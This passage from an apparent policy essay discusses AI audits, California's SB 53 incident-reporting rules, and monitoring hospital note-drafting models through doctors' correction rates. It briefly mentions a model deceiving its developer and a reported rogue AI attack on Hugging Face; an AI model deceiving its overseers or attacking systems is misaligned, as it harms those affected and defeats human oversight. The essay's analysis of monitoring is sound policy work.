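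But audits also have weaknesses. An auditor that the developer selects and pays has a reason to be lenient. A thorough audit may take longer than the weeks between two versions of a model, and a certificate may reassure buyers about uses that nobody tested. The certification of record software had a similar fault. In 2026 California followed Connecticut and Virginia in adopting laws that set up state-recognised auditing by independent verification organisations, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). It is too early to know whether these organisations will be independent in practice. Either way, they will need good disclosures to work from, because an auditor can only check a developer's claim if it is precise enough to test.

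Incident reports reveal failures that neither the developer nor an auditor thought to test for. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The threshold is high, since most kinds of qualifying incident involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the remaining kind requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. California said that the attack on Hugging Face did not qualify, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, Gao (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack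 from a company's blog post.

A lower threshold would catch more warnings, but it would send officials many trivial reports and might lead companies to look less hard for problems. In a hospital, a dangerous draft that the doctor corrects harms nobody and would probably not reach a regulator under any threshold. Only the hospital or the company that supplies its medical-record software can count such cases.

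Continued monitoring is much easier for a note-drafting tool than for a sepsis alert, because a doctor is supposed to read and correct every draft. Suppose doctors normally correct a medicine name in 2% of drafts, and an update to the model doubles the rate. The number of drafts needed before and after the update, for an 80% chance of detecting the change, is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

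A hospital with 1,000 drafts a day would have enough drafts for a check in little more than a day, while a small hospital might need years to check a sepsis model's sensitivity. The software would only have to save each draft with the signed note. The 2024 rule did not require a record like this for predictive tools.

The number of corrections can mislead if doctors stop reading carefully. A falling rate may mean that the drafts have improved or that tired staff are signing them without checking. A hospital could tell which by having a second doctor compare a small random sample of signed notes with the recordings. This takes a few hours a month and does not depend on what the developer discloses.
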